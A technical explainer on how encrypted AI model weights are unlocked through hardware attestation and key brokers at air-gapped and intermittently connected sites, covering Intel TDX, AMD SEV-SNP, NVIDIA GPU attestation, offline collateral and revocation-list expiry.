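# Attestation and Key Release for AI Model Weights at Air-Gapped and Intermittently Connected Sites

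## How encrypted weights are unlocked, and what an isolated site cannot reach

Attested key release lets a customer run an AI developer's closed model on the customer's own machines without receiving a readable copy. The developer ships the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, in encrypted form. The decryption key is released only after the hardware at the site produces an attestation, a signed proof of what the hardware is and what software it has loaded.

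Developers keep weights secret because anyone who copies the file can run, retrain or sell the model, and nobody can recall the copy. Most developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Some customers can't use a hosted model. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* gives the examples of healthcare and finance, where rules on where data may go can prevent it. Elsewhere, NVIDIA says some customers prefer predictable costs to metered charges. Military and intelligence agencies also run some networks with no outside connection.

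The developer is the company that made the model and wants its weights kept secret. The site operator is whoever controls the building, machines, network and power where the model runs. On a typical machine, five online services take part in the proof and the key release, and a site with no outside link can reach none of them.

### Two keys and two chips

The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The developer encrypts the weights W once with a random data key D, typically 32 bytes long, and then encrypts D with a wrapping key K. The site holds Enc(D, W) and Enc(K, D), and can read neither without K. Cryptographers call this envelope encryption. It lets the developer change K by re-encrypting only D, not the weights. But changing K does not protect the weights if D has already leaked, because D still decrypts the files on the site's disks.

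A key broker, the service that releases the key when its conditions hold, can keep K and send out D, or send out K and let a machine at the site unwrap D. Either way, a machine at the site ends up with D and the plaintext weights in memory, and on an ordinary server an administrator can read all of memory.

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) closes that hole on the processor's side. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that runs as a guest on a physical host. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

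The model does its arithmetic on GPUs, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a matching confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the GPU boots into a protected state, after which the system encrypts traffic on PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, and on NVLink, the link between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on performance. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, so speed is no longer much of a reason to leave the protection off.

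The processor needs protection as well as the GPU, because the GPU doesn't unwrap the key itself. It takes its data and commands from a driver that runs on the processor. When a model loads, software in the virtual machine reads the encrypted files, decrypts them with D and passes the plaintext to the driver. The driver encrypts the weights again, under a session key that it shares with the GPU, and copies them through a buffer in ordinary unprotected memory. The GPU then decrypts them. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver does its encryption with a standard library running on the processor, and measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model takes about ten seconds.

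There is always a moment when D and the readable weights are in the processor's memory. If a GPU in confidential mode is installed in an ordinary server, the administrator could copy the weights before the GPU protects them. NVIDIA therefore requires approved evidence about the processor, the guest software and the GPU before keys are released in production.

### Who vouches for what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines a common vocabulary for attestation. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards. The document's use cases include a manufacturer that wants to protect a machine-learning model inside a device it has sold, possibly from the customer who bought it.

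Unlocking the weights starts with measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that the machine computes from a piece of software before running it. Changing even one byte of the software changes the fingerprint. Each stage of start-up measures the next, so the firmware measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The hardware then signs the measurements, which together with the signature are called evidence.

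Evidence alone proves little, because anyone can generate a key and sign a list of hashes with it. RFC 9334 therefore defines two further roles. An Endorser vouches that the signing key belongs to a real chip, and a Reference Value Provider specifies which hashes are acceptable.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who fills it here | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The confidential VM and each GPU | Evidence |
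| Endorser | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU | Endorsements, such as a certificate for one chip's signing key |
| Reference value provider | NVIDIA for GPU firmware and drivers, the developer for its own virtual machine image | Reference values, the known-good measurements |
| Verifier | A program that a chip maker, the developer or the site may run | A result: whether the evidence passed |
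| Relying party | The key broker | The key, if its policy allows |

Collateral is everything the verifier needs besides the evidence: endorsements, reference values, patch-level data, and revocation notices, which are signed statements that a certificate is no longer valid.

An endorsement shows only that a chip is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from its usual supplier. Similarly, a stranger's genuine processor passes the same test as the customer's, so a developer who cares which machine gets the key to the weights has to name particular chips in the release policy.

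The attestation result can reach the key broker in two ways. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to the broker. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the broker, which consults the verifier. Both fail if the verifier is unreachable. RFC 9334 also allows the verifier and the relying party (here, the key broker) to run on the same machine, with no network protocol between them. An isolated site needs that arrangement or something close to it.

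Evidence is a signed file, so a site operator could also replay it, recording good evidence on Monday and submitting it again on Tuesday from a tampered machine. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the hardware includes the nonce in what it signs. If the right nonce comes back, the hardware must have signed the evidence after the nonce was created.

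A nonce shows only that the machine signed its measurements after the nonce was issued. It supplies no date. The machine may have taken the measurements at boot, long before it signed them, and its state may change a moment after signing. A nonce also doesn't make the collateral any newer, so a verifier using a year-old revocation list will accept a fresh signature from a chip whose certificate the maker revoked eleven months ago. Nonces are still useful at an isolated site because any machine on the local network can issue one without an outside link, and the machine under test doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

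### A connected start, from power-on to GPU memory

This example uses a new server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, a working internet link, and a key broker that the developer runs. The developer has already built and signed a virtual machine image, encrypted the weights and written a release policy. The order of events comes from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, although that document puts the key store on the customer's premises. The steps that involve the processor come from Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*.

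1. The server powers on. At the first boot its firmware prepares a platform manifest, a file that describes the processors and contains their shared keys, encrypted so that only Intel can read them. Registration software sends the manifest to Intel, which recognises genuine chips and issues a certificate for the platform.
2. The site operator's host software launches the confidential VM from the developer's image and assigns the GPUs to it. The processor measures the image. The host runs no NVIDIA driver; the driver is inside the virtual machine.
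3. The driver opens an encrypted session with each GPU.
4. The verifier sends a nonce.
5. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report. This contains the measurements and a field that the virtual machine fills in, typically with the nonce and the public half of a new key pair. An isolated Intel program on the same host, the quoting enclave, checks that the report came from this machine and signs it. Intel calls the signed report a quote. Each GPU signs a report of its own.
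6. The verifier follows the quote's signature up a chain of certificates to Intel's root certificate. It checks the patch level of the TDX components, the measurements and the nonce. It puts the GPU reports through a similar check against NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. Unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a revoked certificate each end the process here.
7. The key broker compares the result with its policy and sends the key over a channel that only this virtual machine can read, since only it holds the private half of the key pair.
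8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, the driver moves them to the GPUs, and the model starts to take requests. The driver also keeps what NVIDIA calls a ready-state, a flag that tracks whether the system has passed attestation.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model can run without outside contact until the machine stops, unless the developer has added a time limit. Restarting is harder, because cutting the power erases the key along with everything else in memory, and steps 2 to 8 must be repeated.

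### The outside calls

Intel's Provisioning Certification Service supplies the processor's collateral. According to Intel, this includes the platform's certificates, lists of revoked certificates, current patch-level data for each type of processor, and identity information for Intel's own enclaves. Intel requires production systems to keep collateral in a local cache rather than request it from the service each time they need it, so connected sites already run part of what an isolated site needs.

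AMD's counterpart is the Key Distribution Service, which returns a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) certificate along with the intermediate and root certificates above it. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the VCEK certificate's format. Each VCEK certificate covers one physical processor with one set of firmware, according to an IETF wiki page. A site that updates its AMD firmware therefore needs a new certificate. A verifier must also check for revocation. By default, Anjuna's product fetches the certificates and revocation data from AMD over the network at the moment of verification, according to the vendor's manual, *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*.

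NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists three cloud services for the GPU. The reference-manifest service returns signed files of expected measurements. NVIDIA generates these files with each build of the driver and of the GPU's boot firmware, so a site needs the manifests for the exact versions it runs. The certificate-status service returns a status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for the certificate queried. This response is also a signed file, and it is valid for one day in the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

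The third is the remote attestation service, which NVIDIA runs inside its own protected enclave. It accepts the GPU's evidence and returns a signed token with the verdict. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA write that the service calls the manifest and certificate-status services itself. A site can instead use NVIDIA's local verifier, which does the comparison on the customer's machine. This removes one of the three calls, since by default the local verifier still fetches manifests and certificate status over the network.

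NVIDIA labels its remote service, NRAS, the most secure of these options in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, but an isolated site can't reach it. A manifest from a local disk is as good as one from the cloud, provided that it is current, because a forged copy fails the signature check. A local verifier, however, runs on the site operator's premises, so its verdict is only as trustworthy as the protection around it.

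Relying on a remote verifier can cause problems for connected sites too. Intel sells a hosted verifier, Intel Trust Authority, which checks the processor itself and forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets no token at all.

The last call goes to the developer's key broker, which returns the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a widely used open-source example, Trustee, which combines a broker with a verifier and a store of reference values. Its default policy refuses any request without valid evidence. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* documents a commercial set-up with software from the security company Fortanix, in which the virtual machine makes outbound calls to an attestation manager and a key manager.

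### What the site operator controls

The site operator runs the host software, network and storage, and controls the power. The operator also sets the clock. Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many protected environments the only clock is outside the protection, so software inside cannot trust it. The developer has to plan for someone misusing all of these powers, even if the operator is honest, because one rogue administrator or a successful intruder would have them too.

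The developer trusts its own measured code and the chip makers' silicon, firmware and protection of their signing keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that, if that trust holds, a host administrator can't read the guest's memory, copy readable weights from a disk or attach ordinary debugging tools.

The same document also excludes some threats, and several of these exclusions matter more at a customer's site than in a large cloud. It excludes physical attack, but here the possible adversary has the machine in its own building for years. It excludes a compromised administrator of the verifier or key broker, but at an isolated site that person may well work for the site operator. It also excludes side channels (leaks through timing or power use), bugs in the inference software within the virtual machine, and denial of service, which is unavoidable because the operator can always cut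 the power.

The customer also takes a risk, because the scheme does not stop the developer from supplying a malicious image. An air gap offers decent protection, since the image could not send stolen prompts out of the site.

Isolation also changes the threat model because the site operator handles every file that comes in from outside. A verifier at a connected site can check directly with the chip makers whether a certificate is still valid, but at an isolated site it relies on the operator to deliver the revocation list. Signatures stop the operator from altering that list but not from withholding it.

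### Four kinds of site

"Offline" can mean intermittently connected or air-gapped. An always connected site can make every call at any time, while an intermittently connected site, such as a ship, has an outside link only some of the time. Air-gapped sites have no link, and they differ mainly in whether they accept files on physical media or change only when someone replaces hardware.

| Call | Always connected | Intermittently connected | Air-gapped, accepts media | Air-gapped, hardware replacement only |
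|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's or AMD's certificate service | Yes | While the link is up; stored copies otherwise | No; files arrive on media | No; only files that came with the machine |
| NVIDIA reference manifests | Yes | While the link is up; stored copies otherwise | No; files arrive on media | No; only files that came with the machine |
| NVIDIA certificate status | Yes | While the link is up; stored answers age fast | No; answers on media may be out of date on arrival | No; answers that came with the machine soon lapse |
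| NVIDIA remote attestation | Yes | While the link is up | No | No |
| Developer's key broker | Yes | While the link is up | No | No |

The first three rows concern signed files, which are equally valid whether they arrive over a network or by hand. Intel documents an offline route for certificates, and NVIDIA tells air-gapped sites to store the manifests in advance. The last two rows concern decisions about one machine at one moment, made in reply to a nonce, so they cannot be delivered by courier. An air-gapped site therefore needs its own verifier, and either a local key broker or a key stored there earlier. The ship has the same needs if it loses power in mid-ocean.

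Some data also has to leave the site. Intel can't certify a platform until it has received the platform manifest, so a site that lets media in but never out must have its servers registered before they arrive. Adding or swapping a processor requires a new registration with Intel. A site that changes only by replacing hardware therefore can't repair a failed server with just a spare processor, and has to bring in a whole server already registered elsewhere.

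## Checking hardware evidence on site

In local verification, the program that checks the evidence runs at the site but may still fetch collateral over a network. In offline verification, all the collateral is at the site too. People often confuse the two. An air-gapped site needs offline verification because the weights will stay locked if the verifier has to contact a chip maker to check a certificate.

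A site can test whether its verifier works offline by unplugging the outside link, emptying the verifier's cache, loading collateral from a disk and restarting a server. If the weights unlock, verification is offline. The test is less conclusive if the cache isn't emptied, because the verifier may be using a response it fetched earlier.

An isolated site can check evidence from Intel and AMD processors if it prepares the right files. Evidence from NVIDIA GPUs is harder to check because NVIDIA's public documentation doesn't explain how such a site should obtain certificate status.

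### Intel TDX

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a TDX quote. Most of the important fields are measurements, each 48 bytes long. One covers the initial contents of the confidential VM, and four registers record software that loads later. Another covers the TDX module, the Intel software that separates the confidential VM from the host. The quote also has security version numbers for the firmware, a flag for debug mode, and 64 bytes that the confidential VM fills in.

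The quoting enclave signs all this with a key of its own. The platform vouches for that key with another, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel vouches for the PCK with a certificate. To check a quote, a verifier on site does the following:

1. It follows the PCK certificate up to Intel's root certificate and checks Intel's revocation lists.
2. It uses the PCK to confirm that the quote's signing key belongs to a quoting enclave, and compares that enclave with Intel's signed description of the genuine one.
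3. It checks the signature on the quote.
4. It looks up the version numbers in a signed file called TCB Info, which shows whether each patch level for that type of processor is current.
5. It compares the measurements with the developer's reference values. It also rejects any virtual machine in debug mode, because the host can read that machine's memory.
6. It checks that the 64-byte field matches the nonce and the virtual machine's public key.

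Every step is a calculation on files, so none of them needs a network once the files are there. Intel supplies a caching service, a program that holds collateral for all the servers at a site. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes three modes for it. In LAZY mode, the cache contacts Intel when a machine asks for something it lacks. In REQ mode, it does so when an administrator registers a platform. In OFFLINE mode it never contacts Intel, and people carry the files in four steps:

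1. **Register.** A tool on each server collects the platform manifest and other identifiers and posts them to the caching service, which adds them to a queue.
2. **Export.** An administrator saves the queue as a file.
3. **Fetch.** Someone takes the file to a machine with an internet connection. A client program there sends the details to Intel and saves the reply as a second file. This contains the PCK certificates, which the servers need to produce quotes, and the collateral that the verifier needs to check them.
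4. **Import.** Someone brings the second file back, and an administrator loads it into the cache.

The connected machine needs an Intel API key (a password for programs), but the site doesn't have to trust that machine, because the manifest is encrypted and Intel signs the certificates. The exported file reveals roughly how many servers the site has, which some military customers may not want to disclose.

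If the tool on a server can't reach the cache, it can save the registration details to a file. The client program can combine files from several servers and send them to Intel directly. This could help a site that prepares its servers in a workshop before moving them behind the air gap.

Later visits are usually simpler because PCK certificates last a long time and only the other verification collateral needs frequent renewal. To renew it, an administrator gives the client program an empty platform list, which is a file containing only a pair of square brackets. The program can then fetch the collateral without any details about the site's servers, so nothing has to leave the site. After a security flaw, however, Intel has administrators register every platform again and fetch new PCK certificates for the affected ones.

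### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's scheme has no quoting enclave to check, because a security processor inside the chip signs the report directly with the chip's VCEK. The report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory, the chip's identifier, the firmware version numbers and a 64-byte field like Intel's. The verifier follows the VCEK certificate up to AMD's root and checks for revocation. It then confirms that the identifier and version numbers in the certificate match those in the report, and checks the report's signature and measurement.

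The chip derives the VCEK from its own secrets and the firmware's version numbers, so each firmware update requires a new certificate. If the site updates without one, the model may keep running, but the next request for a key will fail. The operator can avoid this by having someone outside the site download the new certificate before the site installs the update. This is possible because the certificate's web address consists of little more than the chip's identifier and the version numbers.

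Red Hat sells a version of the open-source Trustee software for its OpenShift platform. The disconnected set-up in Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* includes a script that an administrator runs once for each AMD server. The script reads the chip's identifier, downloads the certificate and saves it in a folder named after the identifier. The administrator then loads each folder into Trustee at a fixed path where the verifier looks for certificates.

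However, the script downloads the certificate on the AMD server, so that server needs a route to AMD while the script runs. This works for a site that is connected during installation and isolated afterwards. A site that never connects has to split the job by reading the certificate's web address on the server, carrying the address out and bringing the certificate back. The script's first command already prints the address, so this is a small change.

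Red Hat's procedure has no step for importing AMD's revocation list. An air-gapped site that uses Anjuna's product has to supply both that list and the certificates, since the product can't fetch them from AMD as it normally would. Without the list, a verifier will accept a certificate that AMD has revoked.

The site must also load the virtual machine's expected measurements into Trustee, whose list of reference values starts out empty. Red Hat provides a tool called Veritas to fill the list. An administrator may need to run Veritas again after upgrading OpenShift, because new software produces new measurements.

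Red Hat also offers two starting configurations, the Restricted profile for production and the Permissive profile for testing. A developer should confirm which one a site is using, because the Permissive policy allows every request for a key, however carefully the certificates were set up.

### NVIDIA GPUs

A GPU's report follows SPDM, an industry standard for verifying the identity and firmware of hardware components. The driver collects the report from the GPU along with the GPU's certificate chain, so nobody has to bring the certificates in separately. The verifier follows the chain to NVIDIA's root, then checks the report's signature and nonce. It also confirms that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

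The reference values come in two manifests, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its verifier, the program checks the manifest's format and signature before comparing the measurements. A site that plans to update its driver should bring in the matching manifest first.

The verifier also needs to know whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates involved. Sample results that Intel (2026) published for its hosted verifier give the status of three certificate chains for each GPU: one for the GPU itself, one for the driver manifest and one for the VBIOS manifest. An isolated site needs current status for all three.

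The phrase "driver manifest" is a little misleading, because the GPU's report does not cover the driver program that runs on the CPU. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses (settings fixed in the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The driver program handles the readable weights, so something else has to check it.

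NVIDIA hasn't published a full specification of the confidential mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together the start-up process and the attestation flow from scattered documents and experiments. A developer adapting the GPU checks for an isolated site therefore has less documentation to work from than one adapting the processor checks.

### Certificate status without a connection

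NVIDIA's local verifier needs a network connection by default. The example in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* passes it two web addresses, one for manifests and one for certificate status. In 2025 a user tried it on an air-gapped machine with Intel TDX and an H200 GPU, and the check failed when the request for certificate status timed out. The user had followed NVIDIA's deployment guide for TDX but still had to ask whether any offline method existed.

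NVIDIA's *Integration Options* recommends local verification for air-gapped environments and says it has no network dependence "after initial setup", but its comparison table rates the same option's network dependence as medium. These descriptions could both be right if the initial setup stores everything the verifier will later request, but the document doesn't explain how to do that.

The newer version of NVIDIA's attestation software kit solves the problem for manifests. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification*, a program that creates a local verifier supplies a manifest store and a client for OCSP, the standard protocol for checking certificate status. The store can be a local folder, according to NVIDIA's *RIM Store*. A site can therefore download manifests on a connected machine, copy them into the folder and point the verifier at it.

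The download is an ordinary web request. According to the IETF wiki page on NVIDIA's service, the reply includes the date the manifest was last updated but doesn't specify how long to keep the manifest, so each site has to decide. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require API keys from August 15, 2025, so whoever fetches the files will probably need an NVIDIA account.

Certificate status is less straightforward. The table of contents for NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* has separate headings for on-disk and remote manifest stores, but only a general heading for configuring the OCSP client. It has no heading for a local folder of saved status responses.

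A site could try to build a small server that returns certificate status on the local network. NVIDIA publishes a sample command that requests a certificate's status and saves the signed response to a file. Someone could carry that file in, and the server could return it whenever the verifier requests the status. The sample command skips the signature check, so the verifier would have to check the signature on site.

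A bigger problem for saved responses is the nonce that the verifier can include in a status request to make sure that the response is new. This nonce is separate from the one in the GPU's report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a field in the verification result that records whether the nonces in the request and response match. A saved response can never match, because NVIDIA signed it before the verifier chose the nonce. NVIDIA's sample command omits the nonce, so the response can be stored but also replayed.

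A release policy that requires a matching nonce will reject every response that arrives by courier. The developer can drop this requirement, but the policy then needs another limit on the age of responses. Otherwise, the site operator could keep presenting an old "good" response after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. An explicit age limit seems the better choice for an air-gapped site, though the verifier needs a trustworthy clock to enforce it.

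Intel Trust Authority, Intel's hosted verifier, also has a local GPU option. Intel says it replaces only the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, and the manifests and certificate status still come from NVIDIA. The option should help connected customers when the attestation service is slow or down, but it doesn't give an air-gapped site an offline verifier.

### Trust Outpost

NVIDIA offers a product called Trust Outpost for air-gapped sites. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises system that stores both manifests and certificate-status data, and rates its network dependence as "none". If this is accurate, Trust Outpost is the most direct solution to the certificate-status problem.

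Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get Trust Outpost. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, subscribers can download a packaged version and a source code bundle from NVIDIA's catalogue. The source code could be valuable to a developer, who would otherwise have to trust a closed program on someone else's premises.

The same instructions require a key for authenticating Trust Outpost with NVIDIA's online attestation services, which suggests it contacts NVIDIA at some point, at least to fill its store. The public instructions leave the details to a deployment guide in the catalogue. They don't explain how a site with no link refills the store, or how old a status response Trust Outpost will accept. A developer would need to know both before relying on Trust Outpost behind an air gap.

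### Red Hat's disconnected mode and GPUs

Red Hat's disconnected mode works for processors, but Red Hat's published material doesn't show it working for GPUs. In release 1.12 of OpenShift sandboxed containers, the product that runs workloads inside confidential VMs, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* also describes a local mode that needs no connection to NVIDIA, in which an administrator enters the expected GPU measurements by hand, but Red Hat does not support this mode in release 1.12.

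Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Technology Previews* lists disconnected Trustee as a preview feature at that stage. The next release, 1.13, came with a newer Trustee that extended disconnected attestation from AMD processors to Intel TDX. In the same announcement, Red Hat promoted confidential GPUs on customers' own servers to full production support, but still described GPU attestation as an integration with NVIDIA's remote service. A customer could easily assume from the announcement that disconnected attestation works with confidential GPUs.

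A Red Hat planning task for release 1.12 called for internal documentation on GPU attestation in "both connected and air-gapped" settings. This shows that Red Hat intended to document attestation for air-gapped sites, but not that a working offline procedure reached customers.

NVIDIA's instructions don't fill the gap. Its guide to confidential containers covers only the concepts and a connectivity test, and NVIDIA refers readers to the open-source project for production attestation. NVIDIA notes elsewhere that Trustee, when set up as that project recommends, uses NVIDIA's remote service by default, which an isolated site can't reach.

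### Tying the processor's evidence to the GPU's

Even if a site can check the processor and GPU offline, checking them separately doesn't show that they are in the same server. Suppose an operator has two servers. Server A has a genuine processor and a GPU with its protection turned off. Server B has a protected GPU. The operator sends the key broker a quote from A's processor and a report from B's GPU. Both are genuine and pass. If the broker checks them separately, it releases the key to server A, where the weights could end up on the unprotected GPU.

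Using the same nonce for both reports doesn't prevent this, because the operator can pass the nonce to server B. A shared nonce shows that the two chips signed at about the same time, but not that they are in the same machine.

Software inside the confidential VM has to establish the link between the processor and the GPU. The driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU, and the VM collects the GPU's report itself. It can then put a hash of that report, along with the nonce and its public key, into the 64-byte field of the processor's quote. When the processor signs the quote, it ties the GPU report to that VM. The measurements show that the VM runs the developer's approved software, which is designed to use only the GPU it checked.

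This only works if the measurements cover the driver. A modified driver could pass along a report from a different GPU or leak the encrypted session's keys, and the GPU's own report wouldn't reveal it. The question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* reaches the same conclusion and suggests checking the driver through the processor's attestation. One way to do this is with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a disk against a known hash as the system reads it.

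Kostal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a standard format for reporting the combined result. It has one overall status, an entry for each component, and a field that shows whether the components are provably bound together. The broker should release secrets only if every component passes and the binding holds. The binding field is optional and can be "unknown", so a strict policy has to treat a missing or unknown value as a failure.

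The sample result also shows why a broker should check more than the overall status. Both the overall status and the processor's status are "affirming", the passing grade, but the details list the processor's patch level as out of date and include two Intel security advisories. A broker that checks only the overall status would release the key to that machine. The developer might accept an old patch level at an isolated site, but should make that choice deliberately in the policy.

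The proposal, a draft for Microsoft's Azure cloud, makes two assumptions that may not suit a large model. The first is that the set of GPUs never changes after start-up, so adding a GPU means attesting again. The second is that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. Models too big for one GPU often depend on such sharing, so their developers would need further checks on the links between GPUs.

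At an isolated site, it may be simpler to put the GPU verifier inside the developer's virtual machine image. NVIDIA's newer software kit can check evidence within the program that calls it, so it doesn't need a separate verification server. The image would check every GPU before requesting the key. The broker on site would then check only the processor's quote, which it can do offline, and the measurements in that quote would show that the software included the GPU checks. The site's administrators couldn't change the verifier without changing the measurements.

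This design still needs manifests and certificate status from outside the virtual machine, and the site operator could withhold updates to them. Fixing a mistake in the GPU checks would also require a new image and new reference values, which is slow when both have to arrive by courier.

Dropping the GPU check because it fails offline would be much worse. Red Hat's Trustee keeps the processor and GPU policies in separate settings, so an administrator trying to get a stalled system running might relax only the GPU policy. The broker would then release the key without any evidence about the GPUs that will hold the weights.

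### What has to reach the site

The table lists the inputs for a site with both Intel and AMD processors. Most sites can skip either the Intel rows or the AMD rows.

| Input | Signer | Source | Route into an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PCK certificates | Intel | Intel's certificate service, in exchange for registration details | OFFLINE import, after the registration file has gone out |
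| Intel TCB Info, enclave identities and revocation lists | Intel | Intel's certificate service | OFFLINE import; an empty platform list is enough for routine renewal |
| AMD VCEK certificate | AMD | AMD's Key Distribution Service | Download before isolation, or on media; a new one for each firmware version |
| AMD intermediate and root certificates, revocation list | AMD | AMD's Key Distribution Service | On media |
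| GPU certificate chain | NVIDIA | The GPU, through its driver | Arrives with the hardware |
| Driver and VBIOS manifests | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's manifest service | On media, into a folder that the verifier reads; or Trust Outpost |
| NVIDIA certificate status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's certificate-status service | Trust Outpost, by agreement; or saved responses on media, with no documented way to load them |
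| Reference values for the virtual machine image | The developer, if it chooses to sign them | The developer's build process | On media with the image |

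## Expiry and revocation when updates arrive late

Most of the files that an air-gapped site imports expire after a period that suits customers who can download a new copy at any time. A site that waits for a courier will often hold expired files, so the developer has to decide in advance how the verifier should handle them.

A file's issue time is when the chip maker signed it. Its next-update time, usually a field called nextUpdate, is when the chip maker expects to have a replacement ready, and verifiers normally treat it as an expiry date. A file is stale if it has expired or if the chip maker has published a newer one. An isolated verifier can detect an expired file by itself if its clock is correct, which it may not be, but it can't detect a newer file that nobody has brought in.

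A nonce helps with neither problem, because it guarantees only that the evidence is new, not the files that the verifier checks it against.

### How long each file lasts

According to its guide, Intel sets the next-update time of all verification collateral to 30 days after download. If transit and security screening take a week, the site has 23 days left when it imports the collateral. The root revocation list, which covers Intel's intermediate certificates, seems to be an exception. The dates encoded in the guide's sample of that list run from April 3, 2023 to April 2, 2024.

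NVIDIA's certificate-status responses expire soonest. A sample in NVIDIA's documentation, dated September 2024, was valid for one day. NVIDIA may have changed that period since, so whoever fetches the responses should check the expiry date in a current one. The certificate for the key that signed the sample was valid from October 31, 2023 to October 31, 2026. Because that certificate has expired, even a verifier that ignores the sample's age could now reject the sample.

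AMD's chip certificates last much longer. AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request and makes it valid for seven years. The intermediate and root certificates above it are valid for 25 years. AMD's specification gives the address and format of the revocation lists but no validity period. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, AMD sets a next-update time in each list, which a one-line command prints. Anjuna also notes that its own 24-hour limit ends well before that time, so the period is longer than a day.

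| File | Validity | Starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TCB Info, enclave identities, PCK revocation lists | 30 days | Download |
| Intel root revocation list | One year in a 2023 sample | Issue |
| Intel PCK certificate | Long-lived, but a TCB recovery can make a new one necessary | Issue |
| AMD VCEK certificate | Seven years, for one firmware version | Request |
| AMD intermediate and root certificates | 25 years | Issue |
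| AMD revocation list | Not in AMD's specification; each list has its own date | Issue |
| NVIDIA certificate status | 24 hours in a 2024 sample | Request |
| NVIDIA status-signing certificate | Three years in the same sample; ended October 31, 2026 | Issue |

AMD's long periods have a drawback because AMD can't use its revocation list to revoke a single chip's certificate. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. AMD can revoke the intermediate certificate instead, but that would disqualify every processor in the product line.

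When AMD finds a flaw in its firmware, it releases an update and raises the minimum patch level. A certificate for the old firmware stays valid for the rest of its seven years, so the verifier has to reject it based on its version number. AMD's key service supplies only chip certificates, the certificates above them and revocation lists, and has no signed file like Intel's TCB Info to announce the new minimum. The developer therefore has to write the minimum into its own release policy and send out a new policy whenever AMD raises it. A site's copy of the policy can go stale, and it has no expiry date unless the developer adds one.

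### Withheld updates

If Intel revokes the certificate of a server at the site, the site operator can leave the new revocation list off the next disk. The verifier will keep accepting the server because it still uses the old list, and no signature check will fail.

The Update Framework is a specification for secure software updates that grew out of research on flaws in Linux package managers. It uses the term "indefinite freeze attack" for an attack in which the attacker keeps presenting files that the client has already seen, so the client never learns that newer ones exist. In a rollback attack, the attacker presents files older than those the client has seen.

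Version numbers stop a rollback attack, because a client that has accepted version 12 can refuse version 11. They do not stop a freeze attack, because a client that holds version 12 has no reason to suspect that version 13 exists. The client needs an expiry date to detect the freeze. The Update Framework's specification notes that an attacker who controls the repository can withhold new files without stealing any keys, and that the attack can last only until the client's latest file expires.

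For connected clients, the framework shortens that period with a small timestamp file that an automated process re-signs at regular intervals. This would help little at an air-gapped site, where the timestamp would arrive by the same courier as everything else.

Connected sites can also bypass a compromised cache. Edgeless Systems' *Caching attestation collateral* describes a cache between the company's confidential-computing software and the chip makers. The cache runs outside any confidential VM, which Edgeless Systems considers safe because a compromised cache can at worst withhold collateral or serve an old copy. If the cache becomes unreachable, the software fetches the files directly from the chip maker. An air-gapped site can't do this, so withholding is much more serious there.

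In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists in response to TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used a genuine attestation key to sign fake quotes. Intel asked everyone to replace copies of the lists from before 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9. It also warned that a verification tool supplied with the researchers' program contained an old list and would still accept the fake quotes. An isolated site that had downloaded its list on November 8 would also have accepted them until the list expired around December 8.

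### Intel's twelve-month delay

Unexpired collateral downloaded yesterday can still fail to account for flaws that Intel disclosed months ago. According to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, an announcement by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, Intel offers new patch-level data immediately after a TCB recovery to anyone who requests the "early" version. Anyone who requests the "standard" version, which is the default, gets it 12 months later.

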